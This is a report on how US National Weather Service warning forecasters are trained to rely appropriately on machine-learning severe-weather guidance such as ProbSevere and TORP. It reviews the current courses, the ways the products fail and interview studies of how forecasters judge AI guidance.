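# Training Weather Forecasters to Use Machine-Learning Guidance Appropriately

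## Warning forecasters, machine-learning guidance and appropriate reliance

In the United States, meteorologists at local National Weather Service offices issue public warnings for tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and flash floods. They decide within minutes, nearly always on incomplete evidence. Besides radar, satellite images and reports from people on the ground, they consult guidance, meaning any model output or tool a forecaster looks at before deciding. A growing share of it is machine-learning guidance, which comes from models trained on past examples.

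A machine-learning product can pick out the dangerous storm among many before the forecaster notices it. It can also wrongly report a likely tornado over a wind farm. Appropriate (or calibrated) reliance means following guidance when it is likely to be right and departing from it when it is likely to be wrong. People who design or evaluate forecasters' training need to know whether training can help forecasters do this better.

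### The warning task

The National Weather Service teaches warning work as a repeating cycle called I-SPIDA (identify, scan, prioritize, interrogate, decide, act). First the forecaster, or a colleague assigned to the job, identifies which hazards the air around the storms could support. The forecaster then scans the storms in one sector and picks the one to deal with first. According to the agency's undated summary of *The I-SPIDA Warning Workflow*, that choice depends on severity, existing warnings, recent reports and non-meteorological factors. An unwarned storm that could produce a tornado, damaging wind or large hail at any moment always comes first.

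Interrogation is a close examination of a storm. The forecaster examines the storm's radar structure from bottom to top for the most likely hazard, then for the second and third most likely, and also considers satellite, lightning and human observations. The forecaster then decides whether to issue a warning, update an existing one, or issue nothing.

The National Weather Service's *I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (2023) set time limits for these steps: under 30 seconds to scan, under 15 seconds to prioritize, no more than three or four minutes to interrogate, and under 15 seconds to decide. These limits add up to four or five minutes per storm before the forecaster starts drawing the warning. The agency's *WDTD Suggested Warning Methodology* describes an older method from the Warning Decision Training Division in Norman, Oklahoma, which also allowed an experienced forecaster about five minutes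 per cycle. The January 2026 version of I-SPIDA keeps the six steps but drops the time limits.

Much of the close look rests on rules of thumb. Take rotation. Doppler radar measures how fast the wind blows toward or away from the dish, and the forecaster takes half the difference between the two extremes in a circulation:

V_rot = (V_max − V_min) / 2

With inbound wind counted as negative, half the difference between 96 knots outbound and 49 knots inbound is about 73 knots. The National Weather Service's current sheet, *The I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (2026), treats 30 knots as a sign that a tornado warning is likely needed if the significant tornado parameter (an index of how favourable the surrounding air is) is above zero. It also tells forecasters to weigh the numbers against other information and their own experience.

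The written steps of the cycle don't mention any machine-learning product, so forecasters have to work out for themselves where to use one. Prioritizing is an obvious candidate, because a probability on every storm lets forecasters rank the storms in a busy sector at a glance. Interrogation is another. Developers also hope the products will help forecasters decide earlier whether to warn. The Unified Forecast System's *NWS launches Warn-on-Forecast System Demonstration Project* describes the pivotal moment as when radar or satellite imagery shows an imminent or ongoing threat; before then, forecasters may lack the confidence to warn. Acting earlier also makes it harder to judge how much to rely on a product, because there is less on the radar to check it against.

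### The kinds of product, and which are operational

The most familiar kind of guidance assigns hazard probabilities to individual storms. ProbSevere, from CIMSS, a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, follows each storm and estimates the chance of severe hail (an inch or more across), severe wind (gusts of 58 miles per hour or more), a tornado, or any of the three in the next hour. The National Weather Service runs it as part of its regular data stream. An earlier version went into service in October 2020, according to a Weather Service notice. The Weather Service's *Upgrade of Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS) to version 12.3* (2025) scheduled the third version for late July 2025, and CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3* page lists August as the month it became operational.

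TORP, the Tornado Probability Algorithm, has a narrower task. It finds areas of rotation in a single radar's data and estimates the probability that each is tornadic. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* (Sandmæl and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a possible replacement for the older detection algorithm in the national radar network. Forecasters can already see TORP's output in real time, and it has influenced warning decisions, according to *AI Tools*, a brochure from CIWRO, the University of Oklahoma institute that developed it. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) reports a demonstration in which selected offices received moving "plumes" of probability built from ProbSevere and TORP.

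It is still safer to call TORP experimental than operational. The Radar Operations Center's *Software Engineering* page, whose text seems to date from 2025, describes a new tornado detection algorithm as still in development. The center's *Radar Product Improvement* page did not list TORP among its near-term algorithm projects in November 2026, although that omission proves little.

A second kind is learned post-processing of storm-scale ensembles, in which a model trained on past cases converts the output of many parallel weather simulations into hazard probabilities. The main ensemble here is the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) Warn-on-Forecast System, which is physics-based; the machine learning processes its output. The National Weather Service's *Warn-on-Forecast Project* page describes a movable domain 900 kilometres on a side, with guidance at five-minute intervals for up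 to six hours ahead.

The raw output needs the extra layer because it simulates storms, not hazards, so a forecaster has to infer tornado risk from a proxy such as rotation in the simulated updraft. Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, trained two models on 75 days of these forecasts and tested them on 33 others. Both models predicted severe weather two to six hours ahead better than a carefully calibrated baseline that used only updraft rotation. A related product, WoFS-PHI, merges the ensemble with ProbSevere and TORP. In its warning mode, it updates every five minutes and covers the next hour or two, according to NSSL's *Improving the watch to warning space with PHI and WoFS*.

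All of this is experimental. NSSL's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) says the Warn-on-Forecast System moved to the Weather Service in 2025 "in a demonstration capacity". Geddes, Bukvich and colleagues (2025) count more than 100 days of demonstration runs by April 2026 in the *Fiscal Year 2025 NOAA Annual Transition Report*, which extends into 2026 despite its cover date. The project's timeline scheduled the demonstration to end in September 2026 with a concept of operations, which is a plan for operational use.

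The third kind is the deep-learning precipitation nowcast, in which a neural network uses recent radar images to predict the rainfall pattern for the next minutes to hours. These nowcasts matter most for flash floods. Two NOAA systems are similar, but they imitate full weather models. NSSL reports that WoFSCast, a fast neural-network counterpart of the Warn-on-Forecast System, received accuracy ratings similar to the original's in 2025 testbed experiments. HRRR-Cast forecasts hourly precipitation, among other things, over a larger region, and Geddes and colleagues report that it is in real-time demonstration. Neither system is operational. Before building a lesson around a radar-based nowcast, a trainer should confirm its operational status with the supplier.

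### Four outcomes

On any one decision the guidance is right or wrong, and the forecaster follows it or does not.

| | Forecaster follows the guidance | Forecaster does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidance is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a worse judgement replaces good guidance |
| **Guidance is wrong** | Over-reliance: bad guidance replaces a better judgement | Appropriate departure |

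In the lower left cell, accepting wrong guidance counts as over-reliance only if the forecaster's own judgement, or other available data, would have been right. Sometimes everything on the screen is misleading, and training in reliance will not help.

Over many storms given a 30 percent chance of a tornado, about seven in ten should pass without one. The guidance is therefore not wrong just because one such storm produces no tornado. For a single decision, the sensible test is whether the probability pointed toward the action that the best evidence available at the time supported. Following a probability also does not require a fixed warning threshold. Calhoun and colleagues report that in testbed experiments between 2021 and 2024, forecasters typically issued tornado warnings at probabilities of 25 to 60 percent and severe thunderstorm warnings at 40 to 75 percent. They attribute the lower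 tornado figures to a lower tolerance for missing a tornado.

In one invented case, a forecaster is busy with a storm on a May evening while another storm, thirty miles from the radar, already has a severe thunderstorm warning for hail. TORP's tornado probability for the second storm rises from 20 to 55 percent in three scans. The forecaster checks the wind data and finds 35 knots of tightening rotation in the same place on successive scans and at several heights. The surrounding air also favours tornadoes, so the forecaster is right to follow TORP and issues a tornado warning. Calhoun and colleagues describe a similar case from their demonstration, in which a forecaster noticed a TORP signal while deciding on a severe thunderstorm warning, looked more closely and saw the circulation strengthening. The office then issued a tornado warning.

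In November the same forecaster faces a shallow line of storms with little lightning. ProbSevere gives an 8 percent chance of severe weather, but the radar shows winds of 55 knots within 1,500 feet of the ground, and an airport the line has just crossed measured a gust of 62 miles per hour. It would be a mistake to issue no warning because of the low probability. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* lists shallow and low-lightning storms among those that often get low probabilities, so the forecaster has a reason to discount the number as well as direct evidence against it. The forecaster did not need to know how the storm turned out in either case.

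Both decisions depended on examining the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence, and in the I-SPIDA cycle it would shorten the three or four minutes of interrogation. It is a habit, unlike over-reliance, which is an outcome. A forecaster who had warned in May on the 55 percent alone would have made the correct decision by a method that fails in November, and a trainer who scored only the warnings would miss this.

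### Why more trust is not the goal

Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the product, namely how far it deserves to be relied on and for which storms. The literature does not always separate them this way. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern quotes a definition of trust as the degree to which someone relies on, or puts faith in, someone or something under uncertainty, which combines the attitude with the behaviour. McGovern also presents an argument that trustworthiness is perceptual, a matter of how the person sees the product. That may well describe how forecasters come to adopt a tool, but it is awkward for judging training, because a course that only made a product look better would then have made it more trustworthy. It is safer to treat trustworthiness as a property of the product that can be checked against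 storm records.

Performance also varies by situation. TORP performs much worse in the western United States than elsewhere, and Flora and colleagues warn that models trained only on warm-season cases may not carry over to the rest of the year.

People's opinions of a forecast model don't always match its measured performance. In a 2024 testbed experiment that McGovern summarises, participants compared seven-day forecasts from three AI models with those of the Global Forecast System, a conventional physics-based model. Their ratings favoured the conventional model more often than objective scores did, probably because its maps showed more realistic detail. Seven-day forecasts differ greatly from tornado warnings, but realistic-looking images could also sway warning forecasters.

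Researchers interviewed 29 Weather Service forecasters between 2021 and 2023 about prototype guidance for severe weather and coastal fog. The forecasters were generally open to using it, so hostility to the technology does not seem to be the main obstacle. Among their worries was over-reliance on products in conditions the developers had not built them for.

TORP's own record shows what blanket trust would cost. With a 50 percent probability as the cut-off, Sandmæl and colleagues found that it detected 57 percent of tornadic cases and that half of its detections were false alarms. Take 100 detections, then, of which 50 are tornadic, and three imaginary forecasters:

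| | Tornadic detections followed (of 50) | False detections followed (of 50) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every detection | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Follows 60, without discrimination | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Follows 60, after checking each | 45 | 15 | 80 |

The second and third forecasters rely on TORP equally often, and a survey might find that they trust it equally, but only the third benefits much from it. The count treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, which forecasters would not accept, and the third forecaster's five missed tornadoes might outweigh the false alarms avoided. The table also leaves out the 43 percent of tornadic cases that stay below the cut-off, where trusting a low TORP value too much can lead a forecaster to miss a tornado.

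Less trust would be no better, because a forecaster who discards the product loses the true detections along with the false ones. The tornado plumes in the demonstration gave probabilities that were too high across the whole range, and one forecaster told Calhoun and colleagues that "a little hot" was welcome, but not so hot that "you discard it as being overdone". Training has to turn the second forecaster into the third, and a course could do that without changing how often anyone follows the guidance.

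## The training forecasters now receive

New Weather Service forecasters learn warning work mainly through the Radar and Applications Course, which federal instructors and their university partner CIWRO teach from Norman. It began in 1990 as three and a half weeks of classes there. Since 1997 students have done most of it remotely, travelling to Norman only for a final workshop. Forecasters need the course to advance through the agency's career grades, according to the orientation notes for the National Weather Service's *Radar & Applications Course (RAC)*.

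### The core course

In the same notes, the instructors tell students to expect over 100 hours of work. That total evidently includes the 40-hour workshop, because the topic times in the outline of the National Weather Service's *Radar & Applications Course* add up to only 63 to 65 hours online. Students also need a separate 15-to-20-hour course on AWIPS, the forecaster's workstation.

Radar and storms take up most of the online time. Students spend nine hours on how the radar works, ten to twelve on its products and the algorithms behind them, and thirteen on storm structure, in an order that follows the I-SPIDA steps. Eleven hours go to warnings. Flash floods get seven and a half, including ten short drills in which the student watches a task, repeats it on archived data and takes a quiz. Team communication and the forecaster's own health together get one hour.

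Most lessons are recordings that students watch alone, and a few are live webinars. Each ends in a quiz with a pass mark of 70 to 80 percent. Students also take an exam on Hazard Services, the software for issuing warnings. A training officer at their own office watches them carry out set tasks, and the pass mark is 70 percent. The quizzes test whether students have absorbed the lesson and the exam tests whether they can use the software, so neither is much of a test of their judgement during a storm.

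Students practise judgement at the five-day workshop, where they typically work in groups of three through past storms replayed at their original pace on the Weather Event Simulator. They must finish the online part first, because the instructors want to spend the week on higher-order skills. The workshop seems the most natural place in the core course to practise following and overruling guidance. The published outline mentions exercises, simulations and presentations on current and future tools, but no exercise of that kind.

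The course already teaches forecasters to distrust data in particular situations. One three-hour topic covers contamination from wind farms and from side lobes, which are stray parts of the radar beam that pick up echoes from the wrong direction. A forecaster who knows how a wind farm affects velocity data has most of the knowledge needed to discount a tornado probability that an algorithm computed from it. But the course doesn't connect the bad input to the product's output.

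### The Warning Operations Course and seasonal refreshers

The Warning Operations Course follows the core course. Any forecaster may take it, but most students are in their second or third year. The National Weather Service's *Warning Operations Course* page lists four tracks, each combining online lessons with some mix of webinars, exercises and simulations. A facilitator in the local office, often the science and operations officer, guides the students.

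The severe weather track is the longest. The National Weather Service's *Warning Operations Course Severe Track* page describes a 2024 version that takes about 26 hours and ends with a two-and-a-half-hour simulation. The track also includes a forecast challenge, a game-like exercise in which forecasters judge where severe weather is most likely and what type it will be, then attend a live debrief. Because forecasters get a score and expert feedback, the challenge is a promising format for practicing with machine-learning guidance. It currently covers the regional environment before storms form, but not warning decisions for individual storms.

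The topic times listed on the National Weather Service's *Warning Operations Course (WOC) Winter Track* page add up to 23 and a half hours. The agency's *Warning Operations Course (WOC) Flash Flood Track* page lists 44 lessons for the 2025 version and a total time of about 19 hours, including five optional hours. The flash flood track's simulation was also optional, and the developers were still working on it when they released the lessons.

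In the 2025 version of the National Weather Service's *Warning Operations Course (WOC)*, the human factors track is the shortest, at about nine hours, and the most closely related to reliance. An hour and a half covers how forecasters think during warnings: cognitive tendencies, decision styles, intuition and the growth of expertise. Another 80 minutes cover how to trace the root cause of a bad outcome and run a review after an event. The topic descriptions mention neither automation nor machine learning. They are only a sentence or two long, so a lesson may still touch on automation bias, but course designers should not assume that it does.

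Few experienced forecasters have time for whole tracks every year. WDTD published one complaint that the course was too long to fit around rotating shifts and bad weather. It responded with Seasonal Readiness, in which a local training officer picks a handful of lessons before the severe, flood or winter season. The National Weather Service's *Seasonal Readiness* page for 2023 describes the aids: questionnaires with an answer key for finding gaps in a forecaster's knowledge, and catalogues listing each lesson's objectives, length and last update.

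A forecaster earns the certificate by completing whatever training the local officer requires. This is sensible, since offices in Florida and Montana don't need the same refresher, but it means the certificate doesn't show which products a forecaster has studied. For example, an officer who thinks the forecasters already know ProbSevere well enough need not assign any training on it. To find out who has been trained on a product, an evaluator needs the completion records for the lesson on it.

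### The Operations Training Unit

In 2026 the Weather Service combined divisions of its former Office of the Chief Learning Officer, which included WDTD, into an Operations Training Unit. The unit belongs to a new Human Capital Management Division, according to CIWRO's *Operations Training Unit* (2026). The orientation notes use both the new name and the old one, and the home page of the National Weather Service's *Warning Decision Training Division*, which carried news from February 2026, still used the old one. People looking for a lesson may need to search under both names.

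CIWRO also reports that since 2021 the trainers have taught warning operations to 455 newly hired forecasters, and Weather Service staff have completed 121,354 hours of CIWRO-produced training. The agency has historically had about 2,000 operational meteorologists, so that is roughly 60 hours each over several years. CIWRO says 2,221 people trained through "experiential learning", which is more than the whole workforce, probably because of turnover or because some people attended more than once. An earlier CIWRO brief, *Warning Decision Training Division*, gives identical figures under the old name, so the 2026 figures were probably already out of date when they appeared. The figures measure attendance and do not show whether forecasters issued better warnings afterwards.

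### Lessons on statistical and machine-learning products

Few lessons on machine-learning products appear in the public record. The clearest example is a lightning lesson in the core course's three-hour topic on the Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor system, which merges data from many radars into one national grid. The lesson is included in the speaker notes for the National Weather Service's *Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor Products*, from the 2024 version of the course. One of the three products it covers, Lightning Probability, estimates the chance of a cloud-to-ground strike in the next 30 or 60 minutes. The estimate comes from a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

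The lesson covers the product's inputs and its main limitation, the lack of satellite data. Students hear that the product scores better than the previous version, but the notes don't include how often lightning follows a 60 percent probability. The explanation of the method is also muddled. An ordinary random forest averages all its trees, but students are taught that it finds the most important "trees", which the notes confuse with inputs, and removes the rest.

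The writers marked one paragraph of the lesson to be left out of the narration, presumably because somebody thought it too technical for a short lesson. It describes how the developers trained the algorithm on more than 1.5 million storms from 72 days between June 2014 and June 2015, and checked it on 24 other days from the same period. Forecasters can use this information because all the cases come from a single year, and an unusual storm today may have few counterparts among them.

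The instructors handle older statistical products better in the same notes. The Probability of Severe Hail dates from when hail counted as severe at three-quarters of an inch. The threshold is now one inch, so its probabilities are too high. A stated 70 percent corresponds to about a 50 percent chance of inch-sized hail. The instructors teach students the error's cause, direction and rough size, and ask them not to issue warnings based on that number alone.

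Instructors teach the lightning jump, a sudden rise in a storm's flash rate, in a similar way. Researchers had set the alarm at two standard deviations above the recent rate. The operational product takes its lightning data from a different network, which raised the false alarm rate at that level, so the instructors suggest waiting for four or five. Neither lesson depends on machine learning, but a lesson on ProbSevere or TORP could follow the same pattern.

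According to the same National Weather Service notes for students, the severe weather track has lessons on ProbSevere, and a winter lesson called "Road Temperature Forecasts" covers the Probability of Subfreezing Roads. The winter track also covers version 4.1 of the National Blend of Models, which combines and statistically corrects the output of many forecast models. The notes date from 2023, before the third version of ProbSevere went into service, so a trainer should check which version the current lessons teach.

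Forecasters have even less reference material. The Warning Decision Training Division's *ProbSevere* entry in the online product guide has empty sections for inputs, resolution and technical details, and refers readers to the lesson or to the developers' own page. According to the National Weather Service's *Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor (MRMS)* page, the agency maintains the lessons that describe each product in the multi-radar system but no longer supports those on applying them, including one on ranking storms by threat. The loss of support for the ranking lesson is unfortunate for teaching appropriate reliance, because a probability is well suited to ranking storms.

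Other lessons may exist. The National Weather Service's *WDTD Training Catalog* has spreadsheets listing the title, description, length and creation date of every WDTD course open to its staff, and a course designer inside the agency should look there first.

### What the developers and their partners teach

Much of the teaching about ProbSevere comes from its developers or their colleagues. The two-page quick guide from CIMSS explains that the models are gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The guide also lists the models' data sources and main uses.

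It also lists four limitations. One is the low probabilities for shallow and low-lightning storms. ProbSevere also produces no probability until it has identified a storm as an object. It tracks storms poorly in squall lines, which can distort the trend in the probabilities. Its radar inputs are coarser than the full-resolution data on the forecaster's own screen. The squall-line problem needs more explanation than the single line it gets, because a forecaster may read a sudden drop in probability as a weakening storm when the software has only redrawn the storm's outline.

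The guide includes validation on thousands of storms from 2023 and feedback from forecasters at a testbed. The developers had asked whether ProbSevere increased lead time and whether it increased confidence in warning decisions. These are reasonable questions for someone deciding whether to adopt a product, but the answers don't show whether forecasters rely on it appropriately. For further training, the CIMSS page offers a 2023 recording and links to two blogs, one of them from the testbed.

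VISIT, a distance-learning programme for satellite meteorology, offers a more formal lesson. The session, hosted by CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, covers ProbSevere's inputs, advantages and uses, applies it to case examples and presents validation statistics. Forecasters can watch a recording or join a 30-minute live class. Judging by its description, this is the best-balanced short lesson of the group, although its stated objectives leave out failure modes and it teaches version 2 of ProbSevere.

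A related programme, SHyMet, includes a 45-minute ProbSevere session in its severe thunderstorm course, which has eight modules and takes about five hours. People outside NOAA can also register. The session dates from 2014 and was last updated in 2019, according to CIRA's *SHyMet* page.

What a forecaster should know depends on the version of the model. In their talk *ProbSevere*, Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022) told forecasters in the Weather Service's southern region that the new boosted trees usually perform better than the earlier version and give better-calibrated probabilities. They also warned that the trees are more likely to fit their training data too closely and are more of a black box. Developers rarely describe their own model's drawbacks to users so plainly, and the quick guide would be better if it included both.

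Some of the most useful public teaching material on the Warn-on-Forecast System is a set of slides by NSSL scientists. They present a May 2022 forecast in which the ensemble correctly predicted the potential for extreme rain in central Oklahoma, but also predicted many storms that never formed and failed to maintain a supercell that already had a tornado warning. The slides also contrast the ensemble with ProbSevere, which is good at showing where storms are now but weak at predicting where new ones will develop. Seeing both products fail in the same region gives forecasters a reason to compare them, which a list of strengths would not.

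### Ensemble fluency

The Weather Service has also built a curriculum on ensembles, which many probability products are based on. The curriculum came out of the agency's plan to move from single-value forecasts toward probabilities. *Moving to Ensembles and Probabilistic Data* (Just, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. A forecaster first takes a long test, and the results go to the office's training officer, who assigns only the parts the forecaster needs. The modules cover statistics, what a model of a given resolution can represent, and the many ways of displaying an ensemble. Each short unit ends with its own test. The full curriculum takes up to eight hours.

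In a sample question, the presenters asked their audience which distribution fits the totals from fifty simulations of a day's rain in Kansas City. The answer is a gamma distribution, which for rain usually means many modest totals and a long tail of heavy ones. The heavy totals pull the mean above the median, so a forecaster who treats the mean as the typical outcome will expect too much rain.

More than three-quarters of the curriculum links to lessons from COMET, a training programme whose MetEd website is open to everyone. Forecasters outside the agency can therefore study most of it.

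Just and colleagues also promised to explain how the training would help as artificial intelligence becomes more prominent in forecasting. It should help somewhat, because a forecaster who confuses a percentile with a probability will misread any probabilistic product, however developers built it. But the outline contains no unit on checking probabilities against outcomes or on machine-learning models, so a forecaster could pass every test without knowing how TORP behaves in the western states.

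The testing is the part most worth copying. Testing students before and after the lesson lets the designers see whether knowledge improved, which Just and colleagues list as one purpose of the later tests. The other courses have at most a published pass mark, which can't show how much a student learned without a score from before the lesson.

### Training for users and training for builders

Much of the machine-learning training for meteorologists teaches them to build models. A short course for the American Meteorological Society covers both this and how to use a model's output. In the first part, Cintineo and Lindstrom's *Using AI to predict convective hazards* (2024) presents ProbSevere much as a forecaster would see it. Hovering over a storm shows the probabilities and the values behind them, and clicking shows their recent history. The presenters also break down one storm's probability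 into the contributions of its inputs. Lightning and radar raised it most, while the way temperature fell with height near the ground cancelled out the effect of rotation higher up.

They also describe the limits of a second product, LightningCast, in terms a forecaster could use on the next shift. LightningCast is a neural network that predicts lightning from satellite images. It works better by day than by night and somewhat overforecasts. From November to February, the probability cut-off that gives the most skilful forecasts rises to 50 or 60 percent.

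After a break, Cintineo and Lindstrom take the participants through programming notebooks. The participants first spend 20 to 30 minutes training a network to predict lightning, which mostly teaches a skill that forecasters don't need when issuing a tornado warning. They then spend 60 to 75 minutes measuring which inputs ProbSevere depends on, which might give a curious forecaster a better feel for the model.

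Despite its title, *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology*, the best-known written introduction, is also suited mainly to people who build models. The tutorial, by Chase, Harrison and colleagues, explains the common methods in plain language, from linear regression to boosted trees, and a second part covers neural networks. It uses satellite images of thunderstorms as the running example and supplies the code so that readers can apply the methods to their own data. One of its aims is to make meteorologists less hesitant about machine learning. NOAA's Center for Artificial Intelligence has also published notebooks suited to model builders, for people who want to work with the agency's data.

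Some knowledge is useful to both groups. Anyone who has trained a model and watched it fail on new data will understand why ProbSevere might struggle with an unfamiliar kind of storm. But training a model is a slow way to learn this, and an office with two spare hours per forecaster would do better to use them for studying cases.

### Outside the United States

The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, publishes competency frameworks that describe what forecasters should be able to do, and leaves most of the teaching to national services. In 2023 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran a free online course on machine learning in weather and climate for a broad audience, and it separately trains forecasters to interpret its own products. It mainly produces forecasts for days ahead, so little of this teaching applies to warning decisions.

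### The courses compared

The table covers the main American training offerings. The last four columns cover only statistical and machine-learning guidance, except where noted. "Not listed" means that the published description does not mention the subject.

| Provider and training | Audience | Hours | Mechanism | Failure modes | Verification | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service and CIWRO: Radar and Applications Course | New forecasters | 63–65 online, 40 in workshop | Brief, for Lightning Probability | Biases of older products; one limitation of Lightning Probability | Little | Drills and simulations, none specific to this guidance |
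| Weather Service: severe weather track | Mostly second and third year | About 26 | ProbSevere lessons, depth not listed | Not listed | Not listed | General simulation and forecast challenge |
| Weather Service: winter track | Mostly second and third year | About 23.5 | Lessons on the National Blend and road temperatures, depth not listed | Not listed | Not listed | General simulation and forecast challenge |
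| Weather Service: flash flood track | Mostly second and third year | About 19 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Optional general simulation |
| Weather Service: human factors track | Mostly second and third year | About 9 | Not listed | Not listed; covers human cognitive tendencies | Not listed | General simulation |
| CIMSS: ProbSevere quick guide | Forecasters | Two pages | Brief | Four limitations | Results for 2023 | None |
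| VISIT: ProbSevere version 2 | Forecasters | 0.5 live | Inputs | Not listed | Yes | Case examples |
| SHyMet: severe thunderstorm course | Forecasters, open to others | About 5, of which 0.75 on ProbSevere | Data sources combined in ProbSevere | Not listed | Not listed | Quizzes |
| Weather Service and COMET: ensemble fluency | Forecasters | Up to 8 | Ensembles only | Weaknesses of ensemble displays | Not listed | Tests before and after |
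| American Meteorological Society: short course | Users and builders | About 1.5 of notebooks, plus lectures | Yes | Some, for LightningCast | Some | Programming |
| Chase and colleagues: tutorials | Mainly builders | Self-paced | Yes | General modelling pitfalls | Yes | Programming |

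## Deciding what forecasters need to know

Much of that table is blank or has little detail for machine-learning guidance. But forecasters have little free time, so a gap is worth filling only if the missing knowledge would change a decision. Several researchers have asked forecasters what they want to know about a new product, and course designers can start from their answers.

The Weather Service has known for years that the training is lacking. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Activity* (Roebber 2022), which the agency commissioned to review its own work, puts the lack of workforce training first in its list of obstacles. *Prospects for Machine Learning Activity within the United States National Weather Service* (Roebber and Smith 2023), an essay on the agency's plans, repeats the point. Hiring is part of the cause, because the federal standard for meteorologists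 was then 30 years old and required no study of machine learning.

Roebber thought staff should know enough to talk with developers and to recognise opportunities and pitfalls, and that users should understand a tool's strengths and weaknesses. Roebber did not think every employee should be able to build a model. That is a sensible target for warning forecasters, but the training resource Roebber recommended, NOAA's Center for Artificial Intelligence, doesn't match it very well because the center was then preparing programming notebooks. Roebber's review drew on accounts from agency staff and academics, so it is better evidence that training was missing than of what the training should contain.

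### What forecasters want to know, and when

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. They interviewed 16 Weather Service forecasters, each from a different office, between October 2021 and May 2022. The forecasters had worked at the agency for a median of 16 years, and five were science and operations officers.

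Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a recent severe weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, they rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They rated the full list twice, once for getting to know a new product and once for using it on shift.

| Setting | Attributes that at least 8 of the 16 forecasters called essential |
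|---|---|
| Both training and live use | Comparing the guidance with observations; knowing its failure modes; knowing how it verifies (how well past forecasts matched what happened); knowing how it verifies against other guidance; interacting with it; sampling it to see the inputs behind an output; knowing the input variables |
| Training only | Knowing why it works or fails; knowing how the output is derived; knowing which data developers used to train and calibrate it; examining its predictions for past cases |
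| Live use only | Comparing it with similar guidance for the same time; seeing how it changes over time |

The other seven attributes apparently fell below half in both settings. They included the modelling technique, the identity of the developers, the weight of each input, and which information most influenced the model's output. Developers usually try to show the last two when they explain a model's output. These forecasters seem to have cared more about what goes into a product than about how the model weighs it, although many may still have found the weights useful.

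Some attributes understandably matter only in training, because forecasters don't have time to study a training dataset as a storm approaches. All 16 forecasters rated it at least useful to learn in training why guidance works or fails, how it was derived, and what data it was trained on. One forecaster wanted preseason training to explain the probabilities, but did not expect to consult the explanation on the day of a severe event.

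During interviews that typically lasted an hour and a half, the forecasters reviewed an experimental product while thinking aloud. Nine saw a neural network that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a storm with a rotating updraft), part of a line, or disorganised. Seven saw a random forest that estimates the chance of severe hail. Each forecaster read one introductory slide and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The forecaster then read descriptions of six attributes, sorted them by whether they raised, lowered or did not affect that trust, and rated the product again.

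The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Verification results raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, and information about the technique raised it for 13. All nine forecasters who explored the storm-type product on an interactive web page said this raised their trust.

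A course designer should be careful with these ratings, because almost any information raised them. Reading about the developers raised trust for 11 forecasters, yet a developer's reputation does little to help a forecaster judge one probability for one storm. Cains and colleagues did not measure whether the higher ratings were deserved. The most instructive reaction may have come from two forecasters who became warier, with good reason, after learning that developers trained the neural network on output from one weather model and then applied it to another.

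Reading was not enough for some of the forecasters. One raised a rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the hail product before trusting it further. Another said they would need to try a product on multiple cases, not just once or twice. Cains and colleagues describe three overlapping phases: a first look, study away from the forecast desk, and live use. A single lesson covers the first phase and perhaps some of the second.

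### What forecasters already believe

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines those 16 interviews with 13 more, in which forecasters reviewed a coastal fog product. The interviews ran until July 2023. More than half of the forecasters were also in the first study, so the second is only partly independent of it.

Wirz and colleagues sorted the forecasters into four levels of familiarity with machine learning. Some knew very little, some had a vague idea of it, and a sizable group had read about it or tried a product. Only a few had formal training, including two younger forecasters who had learned about it in graduate school. One lecture will not suit all of them, so a short test beforehand, like the one in the ensemble curriculum, would save time.

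The test should also check for mistaken beliefs. Developers usually train a model once, and it then stays the same until they retrain it, but several forecasters thought that a machine-learning product keeps learning from its own forecasts. A forecaster who believes this might assume that the product has already corrected last month's false alarms. Another forecaster praised machine learning for being free of human bias, but people choose the training data and sometimes label it. People labelled the images for the storm-type product by hand, and experts can disagree about a storm's type.

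A survey of what people want to learn will probably miss such errors, because few people ask for a lesson on something they think they already know. Two or three true-or-false questions would reveal them.

Wirz and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling the product as artificial intelligence or machine learning. They told 17 forecasters about this at the start and the other 12 only at the end. None of the 12 said that the news would lower their opinion of the product. Some became more enthusiastic, and one admitted that they tended to assume a machine-learning product would be better than one without it. Trainers should worry about that assumption at least as much as about scepticism. Another forecaster said that the label made it more important to know where the training data came from and what they covered, and training should encourage this response.

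Forecasters gave these answers to an interviewer, and those who disliked the technology may have declined to take part or kept quiet. Still, trainers seem to have little reason to hide the label or spend much of a lesson defending it. "Machine learning" is the better term for the title, since only one of the 29 forecasters preferred "artificial intelligence". One forecaster suggested opening a lesson by pointing out that a model people have used for years already contains machine learning, which would take one slide.

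### Forecasters and researchers

Forecasters may not need a separate way of judging machine-learning products. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison and colleagues, 2025) surveyed participants in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment, an annual event for testing severe weather products, and found that they evaluated machine-learning products much as they evaluated other guidance. Trainers can therefore build on the questions forecasters already ask about any new model.

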